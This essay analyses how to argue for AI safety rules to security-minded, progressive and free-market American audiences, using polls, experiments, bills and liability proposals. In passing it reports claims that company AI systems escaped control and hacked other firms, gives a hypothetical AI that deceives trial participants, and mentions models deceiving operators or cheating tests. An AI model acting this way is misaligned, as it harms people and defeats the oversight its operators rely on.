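Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States slows down AI development alone. China keeps racing and might lose control of its own AI, so the chance of a loss-of-control disaster falls by only 5 percentage points, while the chance of Chinese dominance rises by 20. Slowing down then makes sense only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as Chinese dominance. If both countries slow down, the chance of disaster might fall by 20 points and the chance of Chinese dominance rise by only 2. Slowing down then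 makes sense even if losing control would be only a fifth as bad as Chinese dominance.

People who think an uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone may favor slowing down in either case, but a voter who pictures something like a long power cut won't accept the risk of Chinese dominance to prevent it. So a national-security message has to explain how bad losing control of AI could be, which warnings about weapons and theft can leave out.

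An AI race can also raise the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. It warns that officials might come to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable.

A testing law requires much less of companies than a general slowdown. A company can keep developing its next model while outsiders test the current one, so a three-month test does not necessarily put the country three months behind. Opponents can reply that America has little lead to lose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

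### Voters want safety and a lead

The Politico poll of September 2026 found broad fear of AI but less agreement about what to do. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives more of the results broken down by 2024 vote.

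| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development because of the benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Politico described the 63% as people who saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. The figure combines 17% who called this "almost certain", 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. A campaign that says 63% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity would misquote the poll.

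As reported, the answers about a pause compared risks with benefits and didn't mention another country. Goddard says, without giving percentages, that respondents were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Mentioning a rival may have weakened support for caution, but the questions probably differed in other ways too.

A poll by the firm Change Research was more encouraging for campaigners. In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most chose stricter rules, and that more Republicans favored them than opposed them. "Stricter rules" is a milder request than slowing down, which may explain much of the difference from Politico's result. It is also closer to what a campaign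 for a testing law would ask for.

These voters did care about China. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high importance to competing with China, while far more gave high importance to human control of AI. However, people who rate two goals separately can support both without having to give up either.

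The audience for arguments about American leadership is older as well as more Republican. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of people under 30 saying so.

### What security professionals said

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national-security professionals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that it sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' referrals, and that 111 people completed the survey between April and July 2026. Most (87%) were serving or had served in the US government.

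The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Its involvement doesn't make the answers false. The sample leaned toward people interested in the subject, though. Eighty-five percent of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, so we can't infer from the results what the average colonel or diplomat thinks.

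The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, misreported this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. The two findings are different, because every respondent could put the chance at 33% without any of them expecting it to happen.

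The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people, and to give the highest chance they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Among people who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. This suggests that many security professionals don't put leadership ahead of everything else. But the 61% includes people who gave the same number for both, and they may have thought the current risk was just acceptable.

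Like the public, these professionals worried most about misuse. Seventy-two percent ranked adversaries' use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to national security, while 39% ranked humans gradually giving up control to AI among them. In their written answers, some wanted to focus on winning the competition and others to put resources into arms control.

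They broadly agreed that the government couldn't test AI systems independently and relied too much on the companies selling them. A campaign could use this complaint to argue for testing, even to listeners who don't want to slow the race, because getting AI sooner doesn't make an army stronger if it depends on systems nobody outside the company has tested. Tests of military systems wouldn't necessarily cover every commercial model, however, so the campaign would have to argue separately for testing those.

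### Experiments with the race frame

Polls can't show how talk of an AI race affects people's views, but a few experiments offer some evidence. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American experiment from 2019, tested three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

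Respondents then judged two statements, one favoring more military AI even if it worsened the race, and one favoring cooperation with China even if America gave up some advantages. The messages mostly had little effect, except that the article quoting Musk lowered agreement with the military statement by 27%. It didn't clearly raise support for cooperation. The articles differed in both speaker and wording, so we can't tell why Musk's had an effect and Hawking's didn't.

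Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the study measured the added effect of the articles but not the effect of the arms-race idea itself. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people apparently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

Diffusion tested the idea itself more directly with its "before China does" wording. This raised the share of people who called building AI at home extremely important from about 25% to 32%, averaged across the six British mindsets and weighted by their size. The wording about the United States raised it to about 34%, so the rival didn't have to be an adversary. The experiment didn't measure whether either wording made people less willing to accept safety rules.

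Framing AI risk around China might still help keep the parties from moving apart on AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found that messages about the threat from China moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign-policy views in parallel, whoever delivered them, but didn't reduce the parties' dislike of each other. The experiment was about foreign policy in general. Even if the result holds for AI, both parties could move toward racing China to build it.

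### Would voters accept an agreement?

A binding international agreement is the usual answer to the fear of falling behind, because under one the United States would slow down only if China did too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that this fear matters. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe kind. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that unsafe development came partly from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk.

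If governments behave at all like these players, telling them about the danger may do less than assuring them that their rival will slow down. But the players risked only their own payoffs, whereas a country that lost control of AI could harm everyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward AI far beyond human ability, with each able to check the other's compliance. American voters might not expect how much of the monitoring could fall on their own companies. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, so inspectors mostly monitor American companies. A campaigner who promises only that "we will inspect China" would be hiding that the United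 States would be inspected too.

More than 300 people and organizations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which seeks a binding agreement by the end of 2026. There is also some public support for international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a *conjoint experiment*, which randomly mixes the features of competing proposals to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. Across seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

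That experiment did not test verification or Chinese participation as features, and no published experiment appears to have tested either for an AI agreement. Americans may doubt that China would cooperate. In the 2019 survey, respondents' average estimate of the chance of cooperation was 48% for making AI share human values, the highest of five issues.

Researchers could randomly show people one of three proposals: American limits alone, the same limits with a Chinese promise to match them, or matching limits with inspections in both countries. If support was 40% for American limits alone, 45% with China's promise and 60% with inspections, campaigners would know to focus on explaining the inspections. If all three got about 40%, fear of China would probably not be the main obstacle, and a treaty would be a poor answer to these voters' objections.

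## Making the case to progressives and critics of corporate power

Many progressives care less about which country wins the AI race than about who owns the companies in it. A campaigner can start from progressives' distrust of those companies and argue that the companies could cause a catastrophe. But some of the industry's fiercest critics think it uses talk of catastrophe to promote its products.

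### Who profits and who bears the risk

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, asked in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, "Who will own and control that future?" A few companies now decide how fast to build AI and when to release it, and their owners keep most of the profits. If something goes wrong, people who have never used a chatbot may be harmed, though nobody asked for their consent. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so even sincere and careful executives may take bigger risks than the public would accept.

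An argument about competitive pressure is stronger than a complaint about greedy billionaires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each skip a safety test, and each skipped test adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster. A company that runs the test alone cuts the added risk from 5 points to 4 and falls three months behind the others. If a law makes all five run it, the added risk disappears and no company falls behind. An executive who skips the test today might therefore still welcome the law.

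The companies' own promises support this argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of racing ahead anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that the public can't hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest firms.

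Sanders's remedy is partial public ownership. He argues that companies built AI from people's books, songs and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. He would use a one-time tax to move half of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund, and give the government enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The fund would also pay Americans directly, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. Those payments could weaken public support for caution, because families that get checks from AI profits have a reason to want AI companies to grow quickly.

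### From wages to catastrophe

The labor argument begins with lost wages. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class*, Sanders asks how people who lose their jobs will feed their families, and what will happen to Social Security and Medicare if those workers stop paying in. He also reminds readers what corporate America told workers about free trade in the 1990s.

His Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, goes much further. Sanders repeatedly asks "How can we rush forward", first about jobs, then about teenagers' AI companions, surveillance, fake videos and electricity bills, and finally about extinction. Readers may have seen most of the earlier problems for themselves. For extinction, Sanders has to rely on warnings from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a reader who doubts them could accept the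 other worries without accepting this one.

A campaigner could connect the list more tightly by showing that one company decision can lie behind both a present harm and a possible catastrophe:

| Present complaint | What companies decide without the public | How it could become catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Which jobs to automate and who gets the savings | Owners who no longer need workers could seize power that strikes and elections can't win back |
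| AI makes surveillance cheap | What data to collect and who can search it | A government or company that watches everyone could stop opponents from ever organizing |
| Data centers raise electricity bills | How fast to expand computing power | Companies could train systems that nobody knows how to control |

The first two rows describe a seizure of power, which many experts also take seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralization of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. But the question covered harm of any size, not only catastrophes.

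Data centers also offer a practical link. In March 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a halt to new AI data centers until the country had strong safeguards. The safeguards would have to keep harmful products off the market, share the gains with workers and prevent higher electricity prices, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office. Residents worried about electricity bills and a scientist worried about losing control of AI could both support the halt, though cheaper electricity would resolve only the residents' concern.

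Six months later, Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar made the argument about control directly. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

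### Testing an environmental message

AI's use of electricity is an obvious starting point for an environmentally minded audience. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and energy in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI could use as much electricity as a country like Ireland or the Netherlands. Others read that it could cut energy use in buildings, and a comparison group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

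| Question | Average with no message | Effect of negative message | Effect of positive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment well or badly? | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | 41.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Will AI affect humanity well or badly? | 32.8 | −10.5 | +1.8 |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment much more than it changed support for rules. Support rose by 5.4 points, less than 3% of the 200-point scale, and the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 11 points. The rise is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which considers only chance results in the predicted direction. That test was legitimate because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance. But even on that test, the effect narrowly missed significance when they left out control variables such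 as trust in scientists.

People who read about electricity also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. This suggests that an environmental message might make people more receptive to a warning about catastrophe, although the participants may have been thinking about climate change when they answered. The only rules the experiment asked about were environmental, so it can't show whether the message would increase support for a testing law.

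Brodeur and colleagues did not report results by party. A comparison between two parties of equal size would have had a margin of error of about 11 points, twice the average effect, so it would probably have been inconclusive. Campaigners still need to know whether the effect differs by party, since an environmental message could widen the gap between the parties.

### The charge of distraction

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this statement.

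AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a fuller case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) It argues that warnings about extinction make flawed products sound all-powerful, which attracts customers and feeds the fear that China will get them first. Governments then debate whether to speed up or slow down AI development, and hardly discuss who should have a say in it. Nurses who know how AI affects patients, for example, lose influence to engineers.

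The complaint is also about money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect society, notes that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It objects to treating superintelligence as more urgent than democracy, the environment or corporate accountability.

The objection succeeds only if extinction talk causes the hype and the hype displaces work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the fear of it. Companies also have their own reasons to worry about present harms, because those harms can damage their brands.

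Not every warning sounds like an advertisement. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives." The science writer Philip Ball (2026), unimpressed by that month's warnings, argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. It does give them an interest in making AI sound powerful, but it also gives them access to evidence that outsiders lack.

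Listeners could ask whether someone who warns about AI is giving anything up, as an executive does by supporting a law that could delay the company's next model. An executive who calls AI dangerous while lobbying against rules can attract investors and avoid restrictions.

Events have weakened the claim that loss of control is only speculation. According to Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked other companies. These incidents are present harms as well as warnings about larger ones. The writer Rutger Bregman once agreed with critics who called AI a con, but in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) he gave up that view because the people warning of danger had predicted AI's progress much better. The AI Now Institute still distinguishes real safety concerns from what its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, in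 November called "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI's threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. Across the experiments, people rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was, and how much it would matter.

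The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

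A campaign therefore has little reason to fear that warning voters about extinction will make them stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But a senator with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose between these dangers, even if voters are very worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could test this in part by giving legislative staff the same headlines and asking them to divide ten days of hearings among different AI harms.

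Sanders's bills could support either side. The March bill combined concerns about workers, electricity prices and the future of humanity, while the September announcement focused on superintelligence and didn't mention wages or electricity bills. A critic could call that a distraction, though the announcement did not withdraw the earlier demands.

### One cause, different remedies

Progressives who take catastrophe seriously reply that present and future harms both come from unaccountable companies. An essay on the progressive site Common Dreams argues that people can't dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while the industry treats it as "a business plan." *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make later catastrophes more likely. For instance, a country that can't agree on basic facts because of AI-made misinformation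 may respond badly to a pandemic.

Some rules would help with both kinds of harm. Independent testers could check whether a chatbot encourages suicide and whether it helps people design a virus. If a regulator can block a release for one reason, campaigners can argue that it should be able to block one for the other. But some problems need separate policies, since a testing law won't raise a warehouse worker's pay and sharing profits more fairly won't stop an AI system from deceiving its operators.

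The shared cause, competition for profit, also explains why companies rush but not why very capable AI might be hard to control. A publicly owned laboratory could also rush to build such AI, especially if it was racing a rival country. A campaigner who says only that billionaires shouldn't control AI therefore invites the reply that somebody better should build it. Sanders and Casar's ban avoids this problem because it would apply to any person or entity.

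### Campaigning against AI money

In 2026, two new super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) made AI companies' election spending a campaign issue. Both opposed candidates they considered too close to the industry.

Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million effort by technology workers and unions, launched in June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Gage traces its money to AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Its main opponent was Leading the Future, a network funded largely by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, five times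 Guardrails Alliance's launch budget, after pressure from technology workers.

*Tomorrow Together* followed in September, funded by Democratic donors. Its leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. It spent $4 million against four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports another $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators.

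Neither group seems to make catastrophe its main message, though individual ads may mention it. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". Gage says both groups believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, and contrasts them with the Anthropic-funded network, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, apparently a sister organization, also threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. But a voter who hears only that a candidate took AI money does not learn why a model might need testing.

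These campaigns could also speed up partisan sorting. Gage says both groups want Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI money, and if they succeed, Republicans will conclude that their party belongs on the other side. Guardrails Alliance did oppose one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, but his opponent was a democratic socialist, so few Republicans would see this as even-handed.

Democrats haven't settled the matter. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, reports that members of the party's AI commission had received outsized support from the industry. All the candidates the two groups targeted lost in November, in a very good year for Democrats. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes plans to keep working on the issue before the 2028 presidential election.

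### Whom the argument might put off

Sanders's "oligarchs" and Hawley's "tech titans" are largely the same people, so an attack on AI companies can appeal to populists in both parties. Those populists may still disagree about what to do. For example, a conservative who doesn't want federal officials to see a company's code is unlikely to want the government to own half the company.

Moderates may find the approach too hostile to business. At an Axios event in March, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called a data center moratorium "idiocy," saying it would help China move faster. Fewer than half of voters in the Institute for Family Studies survey agreed with Hawley's attack on a rich elite, though a gentler version might have won more support.

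The effect on people inside AI companies is harder to predict. Some of them fund Guardrails Alliance, and their pressure on Brockman shows that employees will sometimes join a campaign against their own industry's money. Others stay in their jobs because they think a careful company is better than a careless one, and they may stop listening to anyone who calls their work a con. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) argues that it is dangerous to let companies that want favorable rules fund safety efforts. This worry about influence is reasonable, but a testing law would also depend on what these employees know about how a model might cheat on a test.

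Campaigners could blame the AI race instead of the people in it, by saying that no company should have to choose between safety and staying in business. Moderates and AI researchers might accept this message more easily, but it gives populists nobody to be angry at. No published experiment appears to have compared the two versions. Researchers could randomly assign moderates, populists of both parties and AI company employees to read one version, then measure their support for the same testing law.

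## Making the case to libertarians and free-market audiences

Progressives who distrust AI companies usually want the government to restrain them. Libertarians, who want the state to do as little as possible, think this remedy could be worse than the problem. The Trump administration gave them an example in 2026.

Trump's June order had made government review of new AI models voluntary. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even inside the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce, so it shut the models down and had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the controls lifted. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result a "licensing system in disguise" and complained that nobody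 knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

### What free-market critics object to

Many free-market critics doubt that officials know enough to regulate AI well. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argues for "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against specific abuses. Thierer told Congress that European regulation and state laws together risked squeezing American developers.

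Others distrust arguments based on catastrophe. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warned against "Pascal's mugging", the mistake of letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss override everything else. A campaigner can answer this only by giving evidence that the chance isn't tiny, not by describing a bigger disaster.

Critics also expect rules to protect large companies and to outlive their purpose. An article on Lawfare argued that laws are hard to get rid of unless they have an expiry date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that rules might apply only to developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI each year, which would spare start-ups. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might cover a five-person company that adapts a giant model to read medical scans, but a spending threshold would exempt it.

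A testing law would not settle the dispute over open models, which anyone can download and change. Nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous open model once it is published, but a law that blocks publication restricts the free sharing of software, and better wording won't remove this conflict.

*Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) raises another concern, free speech. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration with power over model releases could extract concessions from AI companies, at first for the public good and later to restrict the content their models produce.

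Even so, Londoño wants Congress to pass a law, as long as it covers only significant risks and limits the regulators' power. This audience might therefore listen to a campaigner who proposes a testing law with published standards, written reasons for every refusal, a right of appeal and an expiry date. Changing the bill in these ways may matter more to them than changing the leaflet.

### Dean Ball's exception

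Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic risks. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he argues that national defense is one of the main reasons to have a state, and that the government will certainly get involved once AI models can serve as weapons. Libertarians who deny the danger only delay that briefly, he says, and should instead "own the issue" so that they can set limits on the state's role. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies.

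This argument turns distrust of the state into a reason to act early. Some of Dean Ball's former allies hated it and denounced him as a turncoat, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*. He has since joined OpenAI, as the Foundation for American Innovation announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), so a campaigner who quotes him should mention it.

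Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, raises a more substantial objection while discussing a similar plan for licensed private verifiers. Verifiers need licenses, access to companies' systems and the authority to demand information, so the plan still depends on state power. Companies would also pay their own verifiers, much as banks paid credit-rating agencies. Stout prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and perhaps identity checks on people who use the most sensitive capabilities. Those measures might stop a terrorist, but identity checks wouldn't help with an AI model that escapes its operators, because there would be no customer to check.

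Ball's argument has the same gap. He worries about people misusing AI but doubts that AI itself will threaten humanity's existence, partly because researchers have made progress on alignment and partly because companies will keep their data away from rivals' systems. Readers could agree with him and still see no need to test for loss of control. A campaigner could reply that testers who already have access to a model can check for both dangers at modest extra cost.

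### Making companies pay for harm

Most libertarians agree that people shouldn't impose harm on others without their consent. A customer who accepts a chatbot's risks can't consent to them on his neighbors' behalf. Taken strictly, this principle would forbid driving, so in practice people tolerate some risk as long as whoever causes the harm pays for it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) proposes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more usual standard of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues that AI companies understand their models better than regulators do, and will look for the cheapest ways to prevent accidents if they expect to pay for them.

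Strict liability also partly answers one of Ball's objections. He despises the idea of juries second-guessing how companies design their software, and under strict liability a jury doesn't have to decide whether a design was reasonable.

But strict liability has the same weakness as Hawley's liability bill, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company that cares only about money will pay for a precaution only if:

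cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of disaster × the smaller of (the harm, the company's worth)

Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. It could spend $2 billion on tests that would halve that chance.

| | Everyone together | The company's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the tests | $10 billion | $1 billion |
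| Expected saving from the tests | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the tests | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Are the tests worth it? | Yes | No |

The owners would skip tests that are clearly worth running, even if a court threatened them with $2 trillion in damages. Real executives also care about their reputations and their lives, so they may be more careful.

### Paying for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging companies for near misses instead. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected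 loss of $2 billion. The company would pay that $2 billion to the victims as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

This would make the company factor the full $2 billion into its plans only if it were certain to have a near miss and lose in court. If the chance of that were one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. If it were less than one in fifty, the award would have to exceed everything a $100 billion company owns. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely. Courts now generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm, while the multiple in this case would be 200.

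### Insurers as gatekeepers

Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A company that could neither afford a policy nor cover the risk with its own capital couldn't release its model. This is a form of prior approval, but businesses with their own money at stake make the decision. An insurer that misjudges a model loses money, while a licensed verifier might not.

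But the most coverage a company can buy is about $20 billion, a fiftieth of the loss in the table, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, still favors a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, ideally through a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Precautions against a $20 billion accident may also make a larger one less likely, but the two may have different causes.

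*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to raise more money to cover damage, including catastrophe bonds, which move some of the risk to investors, and a rule that makes the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt company can't. That rule would give AI companies good reason to watch one another. But five companies worth $100 billion each couldn't together pay for $1 trillion in damage.

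Strict liability could also be expensive for the people it is meant to help. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it would duplicate coverage and raise total insurance costs. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, because the economy is, by Trout's account, largely uninsured against catastrophes.

### No immunity and no bailouts

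Free-market audiences may be especially receptive to the argument that companies that keep their profits should not be able to pass their losses to the public. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance opposes stifling AI with regulation, and in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* it also objected to federal grants and tax incentives for using AI.

In 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered a bill that would do nearly the opposite. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI supported the bill, which would shield developers of advanced AI from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In the table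 above, the owners' potential loss in court from a disaster caused by careless but not reckless conduct would fall from $100 billion to nothing. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass.

A libertarian can oppose such a shield without trusting any regulator. The same reasoning applies to bailouts, because a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. But ruling out immunity and bailouts only restores the owners' original stake of $100 billion, so they would still skip the $2 billion tests.

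### Disclosure and limits on government

Markets need information, so disclosure is a natural request. Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill that would make AI developers publish safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents. One of Ball's readers argued on Hyperdimensional that investors and insurers should offer better terms to companies with a reputation for safety.

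Trout finds that markets provide much weaker discipline when an accident harms outsiders rather than the person who bought the product. A business might read a safety report, see that most of the danger falls on strangers, and buy the cheaper model anyway.

Limits on the government's own use of AI could directly reduce one catastrophic risk, an irreversible seizure of power. Ball calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia". According to Stout, he has also pointed out that legal definitions of surveillance haven't kept up with AI that can analyze commercially available data on a huge scale. A useful law would therefore have to cover data agencies buy as well as data they collect. Such a law would do nothing about a terrorist or an escaped model, and officials determined to seize power might ignore it.

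### Does free-market packaging persuade anyone?

The best evidence on reframing a policy for a free-market audience concerns universal basic income. In *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?*, Yeung (2022) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,530 American adults in September 2021. Everyone read a neutral description of a basic income. One randomly assigned group also read that it would create a level playing field and encourage self-reliance, and another also read that it would limit government and reduce bureaucracy.

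| Message | Conservatives | Their average support (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 191 | 1.28 |
| Level playing field and self-reliance | 218 | 1.36 |
| Limited government and less bureaucracy | 223 | 1.39 |

Neither message made a clear difference. The margin of error on each comparison is about 0.3 points, so the messages could have had a small effect, but not one large enough to turn opponents into supporters. Yeung also looked at people with conservative views on economic policy, the closest group in the study to a free-market audience, and found no effect among them either.

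The conservatives' explanations suggest why. In every group, nearly half worried that a basic income would discourage work, and many objected to the taxes. The messages addressed neither concern. Three-quarters of conservatives also thought Democratic politicians were more likely to support the policy, although the text named no party.

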